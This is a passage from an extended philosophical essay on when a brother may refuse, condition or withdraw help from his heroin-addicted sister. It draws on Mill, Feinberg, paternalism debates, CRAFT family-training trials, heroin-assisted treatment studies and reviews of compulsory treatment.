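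Requiring both is better than requiring either alone, but it protects some people less than others. If severe addiction counts as such a condition, Dana will meet the second requirement in every decision she makes, and only the first will protect her. So it would matter a great deal who judges whether she is making a mistake. Hawkins explicitly doesn't want family members to judge this, because they tend to assume that what would be good for them would be good for the patient.

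### How often a perceptive helper is wrong

Leo has to rely on his own judgement about whether to lend his sister money, but he can at least estimate how often such judgements go wrong. Suppose a helper hears 100 requests for help with risky goals, of which 30 would be ruinous and 70 would be sound. The helper is a fairly good judge, and flags 80% of the ruinous goals as dangerous but only 25% of the sound ones.

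| | Ruinous | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 24 | 17.5 | 41.5 |
| Not flagged | 6 | 52.5 | 58.5 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

Of the 41.5 goals the helper flags, 17.5, or 42%, are sound. He spots most of the disasters, but his flags include this many sound goals because there were so many more of them to misjudge.

The result depends heavily on how many goals are ruinous. If only 5 of the 100 were, the same helper would flag 4 of those and nearly 24 sound ones, so about six in seven of his warnings would be mistaken. Before Leo considers how he feels about a request, he should ask how requests of that kind usually turn out. Buying heroin after six years of daily use has a much worse record than moving to another city with no job lined up, although Leo might lose sleep over both.

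The helper will find it hard to learn from experience how often Dana's plans work out, because she rings him when things go wrong and not when they go well. His refusals also hide his errors. If he won't lend her the deposit for a flat in the other city and she stays put, he'll never find out whether the move would have worked.

### What each mistake costs

Whether 42% is too many depends on the costs. Let p be the chance that the goal is ruinous, L the loss that a refusal would avert if it is, and C the cost of refusing if the goal is sound. Declining gains L with probability p and costs C with probability 1 − p. So it does more good than harm, on average, when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, which is the same as

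p > C/(L + C).

If L is nine times C, the threshold is 10%. Leo should then decline a request that he thinks is 85% likely to turn out fine.

Of the goals that the helper in the table didn't flag, 6 out of 58.5 are ruinous, or slightly over 10%. Under the rule, he should therefore refuse all 100 requests, including those that don't worry him, so his good judgement makes no difference. If L were only five times C, the threshold would be about 17%, and he should refuse only the goals he flagged.

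Leo should also count as L only the loss that his refusal averts, which may be much smaller than the loss Dana faces. If she would lose nine times C in ruin, but his refusal would prevent ruin only one time in nine, L equals C and the threshold rises to 50%. C includes more than the lost opportunity, because after a few mistaken refusals Dana may stop telling Leo what she wants the money for, and he will then have less information when he judges her requests.

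Some defenders of paternalism would ask for much more than a 10% chance of ruin. *A Definition and Defense of Hard Paternalism* (Pope, 2002) sets out seven conditions for restricting a substantially autonomous choice, including strong evidence of significant harm, a high probability that the restriction will work, and the lack of any morally preferable and less restrictive alternative. These conditions are sensible if Leo wants to lock the door, but they seem too strict if he only declines to help, because Dana can still go ahead without him.

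A deeper objection is that the rule weighs being overruled against other harms. Feinberg held in 1986 that personal autonomy is "a moral trump card", which we shouldn't weigh against harm at all. Cohen describes a person who would rather be free to fail than have others protect her, and who believes that gains to her welfare give others no reason to interfere unless she consents. Leo can't satisfy her by choosing a larger C, because she denies that he is entitled to make that calculation.

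Even if we accept the weighing, the formula is also incomplete because it counts overruling Dana against Leo only when her goal is sound, and she has the same authority over her life when she is wrong. We could add a penalty A to every refusal, which raises the threshold to (C + A)/(L + C). If L is nine times C and A equals C, the threshold doubles to 20%. This improves the formula, but Feinberg's objection applies to A as much as to C.

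Pope reports that by 1988 Feinberg had retreated from his earlier position and come to regard paternalistic reasons as always relevant but rarely strong enough to override autonomy. The earlier position is most plausible when Leo would have to search Dana's room or lock her in. When she asks for his money, her wish alone doesn't settle the matter, so it's hard to see why he shouldn't weigh it against the harm he expects.

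### Being thanked later

Leo may hope that Dana will thank him one day and that this will show he was right. Phipps-Morgan (2012), in *Autonomy and Paternalism*, mentions the philosopher Carter's argument that paternalism is justified if the person waives her autonomy by consenting, either beforehand or afterwards. Dana's Sunday instruction to refuse her would be consent beforehand. Consent afterwards is more puzzling. If a neighbour takes your car without asking and you later say you don't mind, you have forgiven him, but he still had no permission when he took it.

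Later gratitude might still be evidence that the decision was a good one, but the intervention may have produced that gratitude. Suppose the uncle who will pay for law school but not art school has a nephew who, ten years later, is a contented lawyer and thanks him sincerely. If the uncle had paid for art school, the nephew might have been a contented painter and equally thankful. His gratitude can't show which choice was better if he would have been grateful for either. In a worse case, a cult could hold someone against her will until she came to share its beliefs and thanked her captors.

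The helper also hears from a biased sample. Suppose ten people each refuse to give money to an addicted relative. Two of the relatives die, three never speak to the family again, and five recover and say thank you. The only relatives still in touch are the grateful ones, and some of them might have recovered anyway, as many people do.

Gratitude is better evidence when it rests on something that was true before anyone intervened. The man with the antifreeze thanks Conly because the glass contained antifreeze, and her grabbing his arm didn't cause him to believe that. If doctors had treated Donna's infection and she was glad a year later to be back among her friends and her paintings, she would be judging by things she had loved before her husband left. Leo can apply the same test to Dana's gratitude. If she thanks him because she is now a nurse, and she wanted to be one all the years she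 was using, that is fairly good evidence that he served her own ends. Her thanks are weaker evidence if they repeat the words of a treatment programme that required her to write him a letter.

Leo has none of this on Tuesday night. He can only predict that Dana will be grateful, and his prediction depends on the same judgement he was hoping her gratitude would confirm.

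## Conditional help and breaking off contact

Leo could attach a condition to his help instead of giving Dana whatever she asks for or simply saying no. If he says "I'll pay for a room if you start treatment," he gives her a reason to get treated, which a plain refusal doesn't.

He can go further than refusing. Suppose he has paid for Dana's room for a year, and she gave up her place on a friend's sofa to move in. If he says he'll stop paying unless she starts treatment, he is threatening to remove help she already relies on. He could also end contact by blocking her number and not answering the door.

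Dana may end up without a room whichever of these Leo does, but the other consequences for her differ. If he refuses, she can ask him again next week or ask for something else. If he makes a new room conditional, she can still get it by meeting his condition. If he takes away the room she lives in, she has to find another at short notice, and if he ends contact, she also loses her brother.

### When a condition is a threat

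An offer is a proposal to make someone better off if they do what you want, and a threat is a proposal to make them worse off if they don't. Kiener explains in *Coercion* that to apply these definitions, we need to know what to compare the person's situation with. Robert Nozick, whose 1969 article shaped the later debate, called this point of comparison the baseline. It can be statistical (what would normally happen) or moral (what morally ought to happen).

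The two standards usually give the same result. Strangers don't normally shoot us for keeping our wallets, and they ought not to, so "your money or your life" is a threat by either standard. But Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats his slave every morning and offers to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does something for him today. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen, because the owner shouldn't beat the slave at all, or own him. Nozick thought we should use whichever course of events the recipient prefers. The slave would rather not be beaten at all, so by this test the owner is threatening him.

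Suppose Leo tells Dana, "I'll pay next month's rent only if you start treatment." Whether this is an offer or a threat depends on what he has done and promised before. The table is based on the assumption that he owes her no rent unless he has promised it.

| What has happened so far | Compared with what Dana can expect | Compared with what Leo owes her |
|---|---|---|
| Leo has never paid her rent | Offer | Offer |
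| He has paid for a year without promising to go on | Threat | Offer, if he gives fair notice |
| He promised to pay until June, and has paid so far | Threat | Threat |
| He promised to pay until June, but has yet to pay anything | Offer | Threat |

In the last row, Leo is in something like the slave owner's position, because he asks Dana to earn what he already owes her. Someone who thinks a brother with money to spare owes his homeless sister a place to live would write "threat" in every row of the right-hand column.

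The hardest case is the one in which Leo has paid Dana's rent for a year without having promised to. Dana would prefer him to go on paying, so by Nozick's rule he is threatening her. But nearly everyone who gets something for nothing would prefer to go on getting it. By the same rule, a man who has driven a colleague to work for a year would be threatening her if he asked for petrol money. *Coercion* (2026), a handout for an ethics course, describes a similar objection from Harry Frankfurt. A merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than before, but he is only making them a poorer offer. Frankfurt preferred to compare a proposal with what would happen without any contribution from the person making it. By that standard, Leo takes nothing from Dana when he stops paying, since she wouldn't have had the room without him.

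However, without him she would still have had the sofa, so if he stops paying tomorrow, she'll be worse off than if he had never helped. This is the best reason to treat withdrawing help as more serious than refusing to start. Leo can avoid much of this harm by giving her time to find somewhere else, say two months.

Even a genuine offer can put someone under heavy pressure. According to Kiener, the philosopher David Zimmerman thought that an offer is coercive if the person making it also prevents the recipient from getting something better. Leo would be doing this if he persuaded their aunt not to take Dana in, then offered Dana a room on condition of treatment. Feinberg thought an offer could be coercive even without such interference, if the recipient can't accept the consequences of refusing. In his example, a millionaire will pay to save the life of a poor woman's child only if she has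 sex with him.

If it's January and Dana has nowhere to sleep, she may not have much more choice about treatment than the woman has. Leo still seems very different from the millionaire, since he is asking Dana to do something for her own sake. Feinberg could agree, because his definition of coercion doesn't imply that it is always wrong. On such a definition, a police officer who says "drop the gun or I'll shoot" coerces the gunman and may be right to. So Leo's offer could be coercive and still be better for Dana than no offer. But if she accepts it to get out of the cold, the clinic can't take her arrival as a sign that she wants treatment, just as it couldn't if a court had sent her.

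The condition should also be related to the help. Kiener gives the example of someone who threatens to report another person's crimes unless that person enrols in a clinical trial. Reporting a crime is legitimate, but using the report to get someone into a trial isn't. If Leo's name is on the lease, he has his own reason to say that nobody may inject in the flat. He has less reason to tie the rent to treatment, and hardly any to tie it to Dana leaving her boyfriend. The condition should be something she is able to do. If the clinic has a three-month waiting list, she can't start treatment by Friday, but she can put her name down.

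### Mill on avoiding people

Leo doesn't threaten Dana just by disapproving of her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a narrow sense of "coercion" that excludes emotional manipulation, wheedling, and mere disapproval. But Mill counted the pressure of public opinion as a form of coercion, so he had to explain how people may act on a low opinion of someone without coercing him.

In the fourth chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill argues that each of us is free to choose our own company. If a man's conduct harms only himself, we may think him a fool, tell him so and avoid him, though we have no right "to parade the avoidance". We may even have a duty to warn others if his company is likely to harm them. He may suffer severely as a result. Mill accepts this as long as the suffering follows naturally from what people think of him and nobody inflicts it to punish him.

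So Leo may stop inviting Dana to Sunday lunch if he can't enjoy it while she nods off at the table, but not in order to shame her, and he may not announce at a cousin's wedding that she is no longer welcome. Mill thought that someone who is spoiling his own life will bear the whole penalty for it anyway, and that we should try to lighten the penalty by showing him how to avoid it.

Many families who withdraw from someone want to reform her rather than punish her. Mill's principle seems to rule out withdrawing for that reason too. He says a person should suffer only the inconveniences "strictly inseparable" from other people's bad opinion for faults that affect only himself. Refusing contact is separable from that opinion, since Leo can think very badly of heroin and still answer the phone. Mill also expected pressure to backfire, because he thought anyone with a vigorous character would rebel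 against people who try to force him to be prudent.

Leo has more freedom to set conditions if Dana has wronged somebody. Mill thought a man whose habits cause his family grief deserves reproach for his unkindness, and a man who drinks away the money he owes might deserve punishment for failing to pay his debt rather than for drinking. If Dana has sold their mother's ring, Leo can insist that she pay their mother back before he lends her anything. He could insist on the same thing if she had sold the ring to start a bakery, because the condition concerns the wrong to their mother rather than how Dana used the money.

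### Protection and pressure

Suppose Leo stops letting Dana into his house. He may be protecting himself, because she has twice taken money from his desk and he lies awake listening for her. Or he may hope that missing him will push her to quit. As with complicity, he can tell which by asking himself whether he would still keep her out if he knew it wouldn't change what she does.

His motive affects how he should go about it. To protect himself, he only needs to keep out what harms him, so he could meet her in a café, or let her in once he has put a lock on the desk. He can relax when she stops stealing, even if she hasn't stopped using heroin. He also only needs to judge what he can bear, which he knows much better than what is good for her.

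If he imposes the ban to change her and it doesn't work, they both lose something without achieving what he wanted. He also has to tell her what would end the ban, since she can't respond to a condition she doesn't know about.

Most people who stay away in Leo's position will do so both for the other person's good and because they need to sleep. The need for sleep is the better justification, though Leo may prefer to say he is doing it for Dana's good because that sounds nobler.

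### Giving up on someone

Kiran Bhardwaj, writing in the Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy (2023), asks when we may give up on people whose behaviour we object to. Someone who gives up on a relationship withdraws but stays open to the other person, and might come back if she changed. Giving up on the person herself means that he rules out, as far as he can, any future dealings that would leave him or others vulnerable to her. If Leo goes from ringing Dana every day to sending a card at Christmas, he has given up on the relationship they had. He would give up on Dana herself by deciding never to speak to her again, whatever she does.

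One way to do this is to stop seeing her as responsible for what she does. The philosopher Peter Strawson contrasted ordinary reactions to people, such as gratitude, resentment and hurt feelings, with an "objective attitude", in which we see someone as a thing "to be managed or handled or cured or trained". Leo would have this attitude if he came to expect Dana's lies as he expects rain, and so stopped getting angry about them. Bhardwaj argues on Kantian grounds that taking this attitude permanently towards anyone capable of choice is wrong. Taking it for a while can be all right if it serves an aim the other person could share, for example when someone needs it to get through caring for a parent with racist views.

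Leo might instead stay angry with Dana, hold her responsible for every theft, and still cut her off. Bhardwaj thinks this is sometimes justified, but only if Leo has his facts right and has confirmed three further things:

1. Ending contact for good is in proportion to what she has done.
2. He has given full weight to what he owes her as her brother.
3. He can still meet his obligations to the other people who will have to deal with her.

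Heroin use alone would probably fail the test of proportion, since Bhardwaj suggests that perhaps only moral wrongs can justify giving up on a person. Violence or repeated theft might pass. Bhardwaj thinks people in close relationships should help each other choose better, so Leo owes Dana extra benefit of the doubt and should withdraw only to protect himself or someone with a more pressing claim on him. This duty is conditional even in families. Bhardwaj thinks it would be deeply harmful to insist that someone care for an elderly parent who abused him.

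The obligation to other people is the least familiar part of the argument. Bhardwaj's examples include people who consider themselves upstanding and shun people with addictions. Someone still has to cope with the person they avoid, often someone with less money who is less able to get away. If Leo blocks Dana's number, she'll ring their mother at three in the morning, and their mother may find it harder to say no.

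This is a good reason for Leo to think about his mother before he goes, but it doesn't show that he has to stay. If he has taken the calls for six years while their cousins have taken none, it may be fairer for the cousins to take over. Bhardwaj allows people at special risk to withdraw, and suggests that those who stay should share the work.

Leo should also consider how easily he could repair a mistake. Specker Sullivan and Niker, in *Friendships Need to Go Wrong in Order to Go Right* (2025), argue that friends who act for each other's good will sometimes get it wrong, and that repairing the damage can leave them trusting each other more. In their example from the television series *Insecure*, Molly turns away a man who had cut off contact with her friend Issa without explanation, because she is sure he'll ruin Issa's birthday. Issa is furious when she finds out and they part badly, but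 they later become friends again. If Leo was wrong to refuse to pay the rent, he can apologise and pay it, but if he has moved house without telling Dana, she may never hear the apology.

### Enabling and tough love

Many people would tell Leo that he has been too soft and is enabling Dana, meaning that his help keeps her addiction going. They have in mind the relative who pays an addict's fine, tells her employer she has flu, and replaces the rent money she spent on heroin. Each rescue is kind, but together they shield her from the consequences of her drug use, so she has little reason to stop. Tough love means ending the rescues out of love for her. Its supporters say it treats her as an adult who can take the consequences of her choices, whereas rescuing her treats her as a child. They add that although a family can't make anyone quit, it can stop making it easy to keep using.

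Two well-known approaches develop parts of this idea. Al-Anon, a fellowship for relatives of people who drink too much, teaches members to accept that they are powerless over someone else's drinking and to look after their own lives. The Johnson Institute's method is more forceful. Its founder, the priest Vernon Johnson, didn't want families to wait until a drinker had lost everything, so he taught them to bring on the crisis sooner. The family prepares with a counsellor and then confronts the drinker together. The Recovery Research Institute's *Does an intervention for concerned significant others increase treatment seeking* describes families as using their relationships with the drinker as leverage to get him into treatment.

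People who warn about enabling are right that some help pays for the drug, as the 200 dollars would, or hides its effects, as lying to Dana's employer would. But the term "enabling" is useless if it covers all help. If a meal or a bed enables Dana because it keeps her going, so does an ambulance. As in the payoff model of refusal, taking away a bed can make her life worse whether or not she uses heroin. She has also lived with the consequences for six years, and it's doubtful that she would learn much more from them.

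Recovery stories are weak evidence for the common belief that an addicted person has to "hit bottom" before she'll change. Someone who has recovered can usually point to a terrible week shortly before she stopped and call it the bottom. But, as with later gratitude, we don't hear from the people who had an even worse week and died.

### A trial of three kinds of advice

Miller, Meyers and Tonigan (1999), in *Engaging the unmotivated in treatment for alcohol problems*, compared the Johnson method, Al-Anon and a newer approach called Community Reinforcement and Family Training (CRAFT). They recruited 130 people who were worried about a drinker who didn't want treatment, and randomly assigned each person to one of the three kinds of counselling. Each kind followed a manual and involved 12 hours of contact.

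| Counselling | What it prepared relatives to do | Drinkers who entered treatment |
|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | Change how they behaved towards the drinker at home | 64% |
| Johnson | Hold a family confrontation | 30% |
| Al-Anon facilitation | Take part in the twelve-step programme | 13% |

The researchers followed the relatives for a year and completed 94% of the interviews. Drinkers who entered treatment did so after an average of four to six sessions. Parents had more success than spouses.

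The Johnson method did badly mainly because 70% of the families decided not to go through with the confrontation. Of the families who went ahead, 75% got the drinker into treatment, a higher rate than CRAFT's. But these families weren't a random sample, so their results don't show that confrontation would work for any family willing to try it. They may have had more relatives willing to turn up, or a drinker who was nearly ready to accept treatment. A counsellor who recommends the method to Leo also has to expect that he probably won't use it.

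The comparison is a little unfair to Al-Anon, which doesn't aim to get the drinker into treatment. Relatives in all three groups improved by similar amounts in their own functioning and their relationships. So if Leo mostly wanted to feel better himself, these results would give him no reason to prefer CRAFT.

Miller and colleagues also didn't test the strictest form of tough love, which is breaking off contact. They didn't assign some families to do this and others to keep in touch with the drinker, so we can't infer from their results what would happen if Leo broke off contact with Dana.

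### Later trials

*Community reinforcement and family training and rates of treatment entry* (Archer, Harwood and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 14 studies of CRAFT with 691 relatives. In the studies with a comparison group, people whose relatives had received CRAFT were about twice as likely to enter treatment. Entry rates with CRAFT ranged from 12.5% to 86%, although the highest came from a group of only seven relatives. CRAFT did no better than the alternatives for gambling, but this may be because most of the gambling programmes gave relatives only a workbook and none was linked to a treatment service.

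Archer and colleagues rated 12 of the 14 studies as weak. Someone counted as having entered treatment after attending a single session, which doesn't show that he recovered. The later evidence is less impressive, and more of it comes from ordinary clinics and from teams who didn't invent the method.

*Primary Outcome from a cluster-randomized trial of three formats* (Hellum, Bilberg and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial of CRAFT in 18 public alcohol clinics in Denmark. Some clinics offered relatives six sessions, and others only a self-help book. After three months, 29% of the relatives who had sessions said the drinker had entered treatment, compared with 15% of those who got the book. The difference could easily be due to chance, and only 60% of the 249 relatives answered the follow-up questions.

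In *Community Reinforcement and Family Training versus counselling for parents*, Siljeholm, Edvardsson and colleagues (2024) found no advantage for CRAFT over ordinary counselling in a Swedish trial of 113 parents of people aged 18 to 24 who used alcohol or drugs hazardously. After 24 weeks, 33% of the young people whose parents had CRAFT had entered treatment, compared with 31% of those whose parents had counselling. The researchers had stopped recruiting early because the groups looked so similar, and with so few parents they couldn't rule out a sizeable difference in either direction.

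The counsellors in Sweden took the parents' worries seriously and encouraged them to do things with their children, so the result may mean that any sensible, friendly support does about as well as CRAFT. It can't show that the support achieved anything, because every parent in the trial received some. A later analysis, *Potential predictors affecting outcomes in a randomized controlled trial of support programs* (Siljeholm and Hammarberg, 2025), found that young people who had been in treatment in the previous six months had about four times the odds of entering it again. Leo may therefore have more reason for hope if Dana has tried a clinic before.

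Relatives themselves may also benefit. The Recovery Research Institute's *Can telehealth-delivered CRAFT improve the well-being of friends and families* summarises a 2026 trial with 126 people in rural Australia. After six online sessions, their average depression score fell from "extremely severe" to "moderate", a larger improvement than in a group still waiting for the sessions. Their anxiety and stress didn't change significantly, and the researchers didn't measure whether anyone's relative entered treatment.

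It's hard to know how far this applies to Leo. Most of the relatives in these studies were women, and most were the parents or partners of the person they worried about, with few siblings. In one early study that Archer and colleagues describe, 83% of parents got their adult children into treatment, compared with 31% of other relatives. The study's researchers suggested that parents can distance themselves more easily from adult children and have less fear of violence. If they are right, this is some evidence that firmness helps, though firmness needn't involve an ultimatum.

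### What to withhold and what to keep giving

CRAFT and tough love share one premise, that families can reward drinking without meaning to. *The Community-Reinforcement Approach* (1999) explains that the therapist helps the relative remove those rewards and reward abstinence instead. The relative also prepares an offer of help for when the drinker seems likely to accept it. A 2011 review, also called *The Community Reinforcement Approach*, stresses that the method doesn't pressure people who refuse treatment.

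To decide what to withhold, relatives identify what tends to trigger the drinking or drug use and what the person gets from it, including anything the relatives provide. Leo might notice that he argues with Dana for hours when she is high and barely speaks to her when she isn't. Because the arguments give her his full attention, he would stop having them and go home instead. He would also refuse to give her the 200 dollars or drive her to the dealer, and he wouldn't lie for her if she missed work.

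Leo would keep up, or increase, the help and company that support Dana in not using. Parents in the Swedish trial learned to support their children's sober and healthy activities, according to *Before, we ended up in conflicts, now we can provide support*. Leo could take Dana to the cinema on an afternoon when she is sober, or drive her to the clinic the day she says she wants to stop. Withdrawing his company while she is high isn't the same as breaking off contact, because she can see him again once she is sober.

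The method doesn't settle whether Leo should pay Dana's rent. If he pays whether or not she uses, the room is not a reward for either using or abstaining, and it gives her somewhere to be sober. He could make it a reward by paying only in weeks when she doesn't use, but then one lapse would leave her homeless.

Leaving someone alone is also riskier after heroin than after alcohol. A wife who goes to bed and leaves her drunken husband on the sofa will usually find him safe in the morning. If Leo walks out as soon as Dana has injected, there may be nobody to help if she stops breathing. He can stay within earshot and still refuse to entertain her.

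Relatives also face a risk, because the person may react badly when familiar help stops. The Danish clinics therefore taught relatives to recognise early signs of violence and to make a safety plan before they changed anything.

Dana might object that this sounds like training a dog. Bhardwaj's argument against treating people as objects to manage gives her some support, particularly if Leo is friendly only because he read in a manual that it works. He can answer much of the objection by telling her what he is doing and why. Siljeholm and Hammarberg mention a Danish study in which relatives who told the drinker that they were taking part in CRAFT had higher odds of getting them into treatment. The relatives may have told the drinkers who were already easiest to talk to, but openness doesn't seem to have made the method less effective.

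## Supplying the drug and compelling treatment

Leo has been deciding what to give Dana and on what terms. Some institutions go further than he can. Clinics in several countries give heroin to people addicted to it, so that it does them less harm. Elsewhere, courts and health boards detain people to make them stop using.

### Clean needles and prescribed heroin

A needle exchange gives sterile needles and syringes to people who inject drugs and takes back the used ones. They may inject as often as before, but they no longer have to share equipment that can carry HIV and hepatitis C. *The Effectiveness of Compulsory Drug Treatment* (Werb, Kamarulzaman and colleagues, 2015) cites estimates that 1.7 million of the world's 13 million people who inject drugs have HIV and that more than 60% have hepatitis C.

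Leo could collect clean needles for Dana and still refuse her the 200 dollars. The needles don't get her any heroin, and without them she might inject with a used one. If he worries about complicity, he can argue that although he is contributing to the injection, it would have happened anyway and he is making it safer.

In heroin-assisted treatment, a doctor prescribes pharmaceutical heroin (diamorphine), usually to someone who has used heroin for years and hasn't done well on methadone, a longer-acting opioid that patients normally swallow to hold off withdrawal. In a supervised programme, the patient comes to the clinic, often more than once a day, and injects a measured dose while staff watch in case she stops breathing. She knows how strong the dose is and doesn't have to steal or borrow to pay for it.

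English doctors have prescribed heroin since the 1920s, at first for patients to take home, according to *Evaluation of heroin-assisted treatment in Norway*. Switzerland began offering injectable heroin in 1994 to people for whom other treatment had failed. *‘This is hardcore’*, which describes an English programme in Middlesbrough, lists Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, Denmark and Luxembourg among the countries that followed.

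### What the heroin trials found

The Dutch trials compared a year of heroin plus methadone with a year of methadone alone, in people who had already failed in treatment several times. *Policy makers ignoring science and scientists ignoring policy* reports that among patients who injected, 55.5% of those given heroin improved enough to count as responding, compared with 31.2% of those on methadone alone. Among patients who inhaled the drug, the figures were 49.7% and 26.9%. For about every four people given heroin, one more responded than would have on methadone alone. The researchers had 12-month results for 94% of the participants, an unusually high share for a group like this.

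A larger German trial gave 1,032 patients in seven cities either heroin or methadone, along with psychological and social support. *Substitution treatment for opioid addicts in Germany* reports that 67% of the heroin group were still in treatment after 12 months. *New Approaches in Drug Dependence* cites reviews from the 1990s in which 30% to 70% of patients left ordinary methadone programmes within two years, though those patients weren't chosen for having failed before.

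*Methodology for the Randomised Injecting Opioid Treatment Trial (RIOTT)* (Lintzeris, Strang and colleagues, 2006) describes the three groups in the British trial. One received injectable heroin, another injectable methadone, and the third "optimised" oral methadone, meaning treatment of a high standard. This design helps separate the effect of heroin from the effect of being allowed to inject, and it avoids comparing a new clinic with a neglected old one. Over six months, patients given heroin used less street heroin and were more likely to stay in treatment than those given oral methadone.

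Patients in these trials knew which drug they were getting. Some who signed up hoping for heroin may have been disappointed to get methadone and tried less hard or left. Many had also done badly on methadone before, so we'd expect the methadone groups to do poorly. The comparison is therefore fair for people like them, but we can learn little from it about someone who has never tried methadone.

The trials don't settle whether prescribed heroin saves lives. *The effectiveness of substance use interventions for homeless and vulnerably housed persons*, a review of reviews, cites one that reported higher mortality with heroin than with methadone (11 against 3, with no further detail), but the deaths were too few to support a conclusion. For methadone, the paper cites death rates of 11.3 per 1,000 people a year during treatment and 36.1 outside it. It rates this evidence as very uncertain, and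 people who leave treatment may already be doing worse than those who stay. Still, if Dana hasn't tried methadone, Leo would do better to offer her a lift to a methadone clinic than to look for one that prescribes heroin.

Employment improved only a little. *New Approaches in Drug Dependence* cites research by Haasen and colleagues in which the share of participants with jobs rose from 4.4% to 10.6%, so about nine in ten still had no job.

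### Whether supply keeps the addiction going

Critics say that a clinic that gives people heroin every day keeps them addicted, and the end of the Dutch trials provides some evidence for this. When patients had to stop the prescribed heroin, 94 of the 115 who had responded to it (82%) quickly got worse. After a year of treatment, most of them were apparently no closer to managing without heroin.

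Supporters can reply that people with diabetes also get worse when a doctor takes away their insulin. The patients were addicted before they came to the clinic, and most would have kept buying heroin from dealers. If the clinic's purpose is to make life with an addiction healthier and more stable, a relapse after treatment stops shows that it was working.

In the earlier payoff model, a day with heroin was worth 10 − 6x to Dana and a day without it 8 − 6x. A clinic can reduce the 6x penalty for recent use by sparing her some of the debt, infection and trouble with the police. Suppose it halves the penalty to 3x. Using every day then gives her 7 instead of 4. Never using still gives her 8, so she gains only 1 by stopping instead of 4.

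The critics are therefore right that supplying the drug can weaken someone's reason to give it up. This could leave a person who would have quit next year worse off, but it is much better for someone who would otherwise have spent another ten years at 4, or died. Clinics try to select the second group by requiring a long history of failed treatment. They will sometimes be wrong, but the rule is much better than offering heroin to anybody who asks.

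Stopping the treatment raises another problem. The Dutch researchers improved these patients' lives for a year and then withdrew the treatment that had helped them. As with the room that Leo stops paying for, this may have left some of them worse off than if they had never been helped. Before a clinic starts prescribing heroin, it should know who will pay for treatment after the first year.

None of this supports giving Dana 200 dollars. The patients in the trials got a known dose of a clean drug with a nurse in the room, and they saw a doctor regularly. Leo's money would buy a bag of unknown strength from a dealer who doesn't care whether she survives. It would save her from having to steal, as a clinic would, but it would provide few of a clinic's other benefits.

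### Losing autonomy now to have more later

Those who want to compel treatment often say they are defending the person's autonomy. They can start from Mill's argument in *On Liberty* that the law should treat as void any contract in which a man sells himself into slavery. We normally leave people's choices alone out of regard for their liberty, but this man is giving up all future use of his, so that reason no longer applies. Mill concludes that the principle of freedom can't require that he "should be free not to be free".

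Caplan (2008), in *Denying autonomy in order to create it*, gives the corresponding idea about addiction its best-known title. Caplan's subject is mandatory treatment, including treatment with naltrexone, a drug that blocks the effects of heroin. An argument for compelling treatment on these grounds needs four premises:

1. Severe addiction takes away much of a person's ability to run her own life.
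2. Compulsory treatment would restore it.
3. Nothing less restrictive would do so.
4. We may override someone's decisions for a while if she will be better able to make them afterwards.

Mill's example supports much less than this. He asks the state only to refuse to enforce the contract, not to detain the would-be slave until he changes his mind. In the terms used here, the state is declining to help, whereas compulsory treatment is a form of prevention. Slavery is also permanent, but most people with an addiction eventually recover. Mill's reasoning is a better justification for Leo keeping his 200 dollars than for a court detaining Dana.

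Foddy and Savulescu would reject the first premise. *Addiction, Competence and Coercion* (2014) accepts something like it, but does not easily turn it into a rule. It describes a son walking barefoot over broken glass towards a cliff, reaching for fruit that he says he no longer much wants. He can see the edge, and when he reflects, he agrees that each small step brings him closer to it, but he never keeps this in mind long enough to turn round. He would pass a standard competence test, which looks at a single occasion, because he struggles to control what he does over months. The article therefore proposes testing a person's control over time.

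Such a test would still leave a problem of timing. Early in an addiction, when treatment might do most good, the person hasn't suffered enough harm to justify detention, and by the time they have, it may be too late. One could try to predict who will come to severe harm, but the article casts doubt on whether current evidence is strong enough. Combining several genetic tests, for instance, predicts addiction no better than asking about family history. The article concludes that compulsion could be justified only in extremely severe cases and with extraordinary safeguards.

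*Forced to be free?* (Levy, 2012) stops well short of defending compulsion, despite its title. The article is about medical consent in general and mentions addiction only in passing. It cites evidence that people reason badly about things that matter to them. In one experiment, volunteers listened to messages obscured by heavy static, which they could clear by pressing a button. Smokers pressed it less often than non-smokers when the message linked smoking to cancer, and more often when the message disputed the link.

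Levy argues that we ask for patients' consent to protect their autonomy, so if biases stop patients from pursuing their own goals, doctors should put some pressure on them to reconsider. A specialist might tell a patient that she will regret her choice, or have her meet people who chose differently. A patient likely to back out as an operation approaches might have to attend several counselling sessions before withdrawing her consent, especially if she had agreed to this in advance. But Levy insists that the patient must make the final decision. Trout, replying in *Forced to be Right* (2012), thinks this gives present preferences too much weight. Trout thinks we should give these preferences less weight if people themselves would agree that they overvalue them.

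The fourth premise has a deeper difficulty, because "autonomy" can mean either the capacity to run one's life or the authority to do so. A month in hospital could reduce Dana's capacity now and increase it later. But it makes less sense to say that the hospital can ignore her authority today and make up for it by giving her more next year, since she was entitled to that authority all along. Anyone who uses the argument has to show either that she has temporarily lost the authority or that the later gain is important enough to justify violating it.

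Kopelman (2004), in *On Distinguishing Justifiable from Unjustifiable Paternalism*, describes the case of Dax Cowart, who suffered burns over 67% of his body in a gas explosion. Doctors treated him for months while he asked them to stop. At first he was disoriented and hallucinating, so a soft paternalist could defend treating him. Later he was clear and consistent, and two psychiatrists found him able to decide, but his doctors still wouldn't honour his refusals. Cowart recovered, became a lawyer and says he is happy to be alive. By most measures the treatment gave him back his autonomy, but he still says that the result wasn't worth the suffering and that his doctors should have respected his refusal.

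Kopelman accepts that committing someone to hospital temporarily may eventually increase their liberty. But those seeking to commit a person must prove that the person lacks capacity or is a danger, and must also meet conditions like Pope's, including proof that the method works. This burden of proof seems rightly placed. Doctors could hold Dana overnight if she is too confused after an overdose to understand what has happened, but holding her for six months would require good evidence that compulsory treatment works.

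### Reviews of compulsory treatment

Researchers distinguish compulsory treatment, which a person can't refuse, from coerced treatment, in which she chooses between treatment and something worse, such as prison. American drug courts offer coerced treatment. Werb and colleagues reviewed only compulsory treatment and found nine studies, covering 10,699 people. They judged that the evidence didn't, on the whole, show that compulsion improved outcomes, and that some of it suggested harm.

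They counted two studies as finding benefits, but neither shows that compulsion helped. In Dallas, 21% of people who completed a compulsory six-month programme were imprisoned over the next two years, compared with 30% of those who dropped out. But offenders on ordinary probation did about as well as those who completed it, at 23%. In Portland, Oregon, women who spent longer in treatment were less likely to use drugs in the week after leaving, but the study did not compare them with women who weren't compelled.

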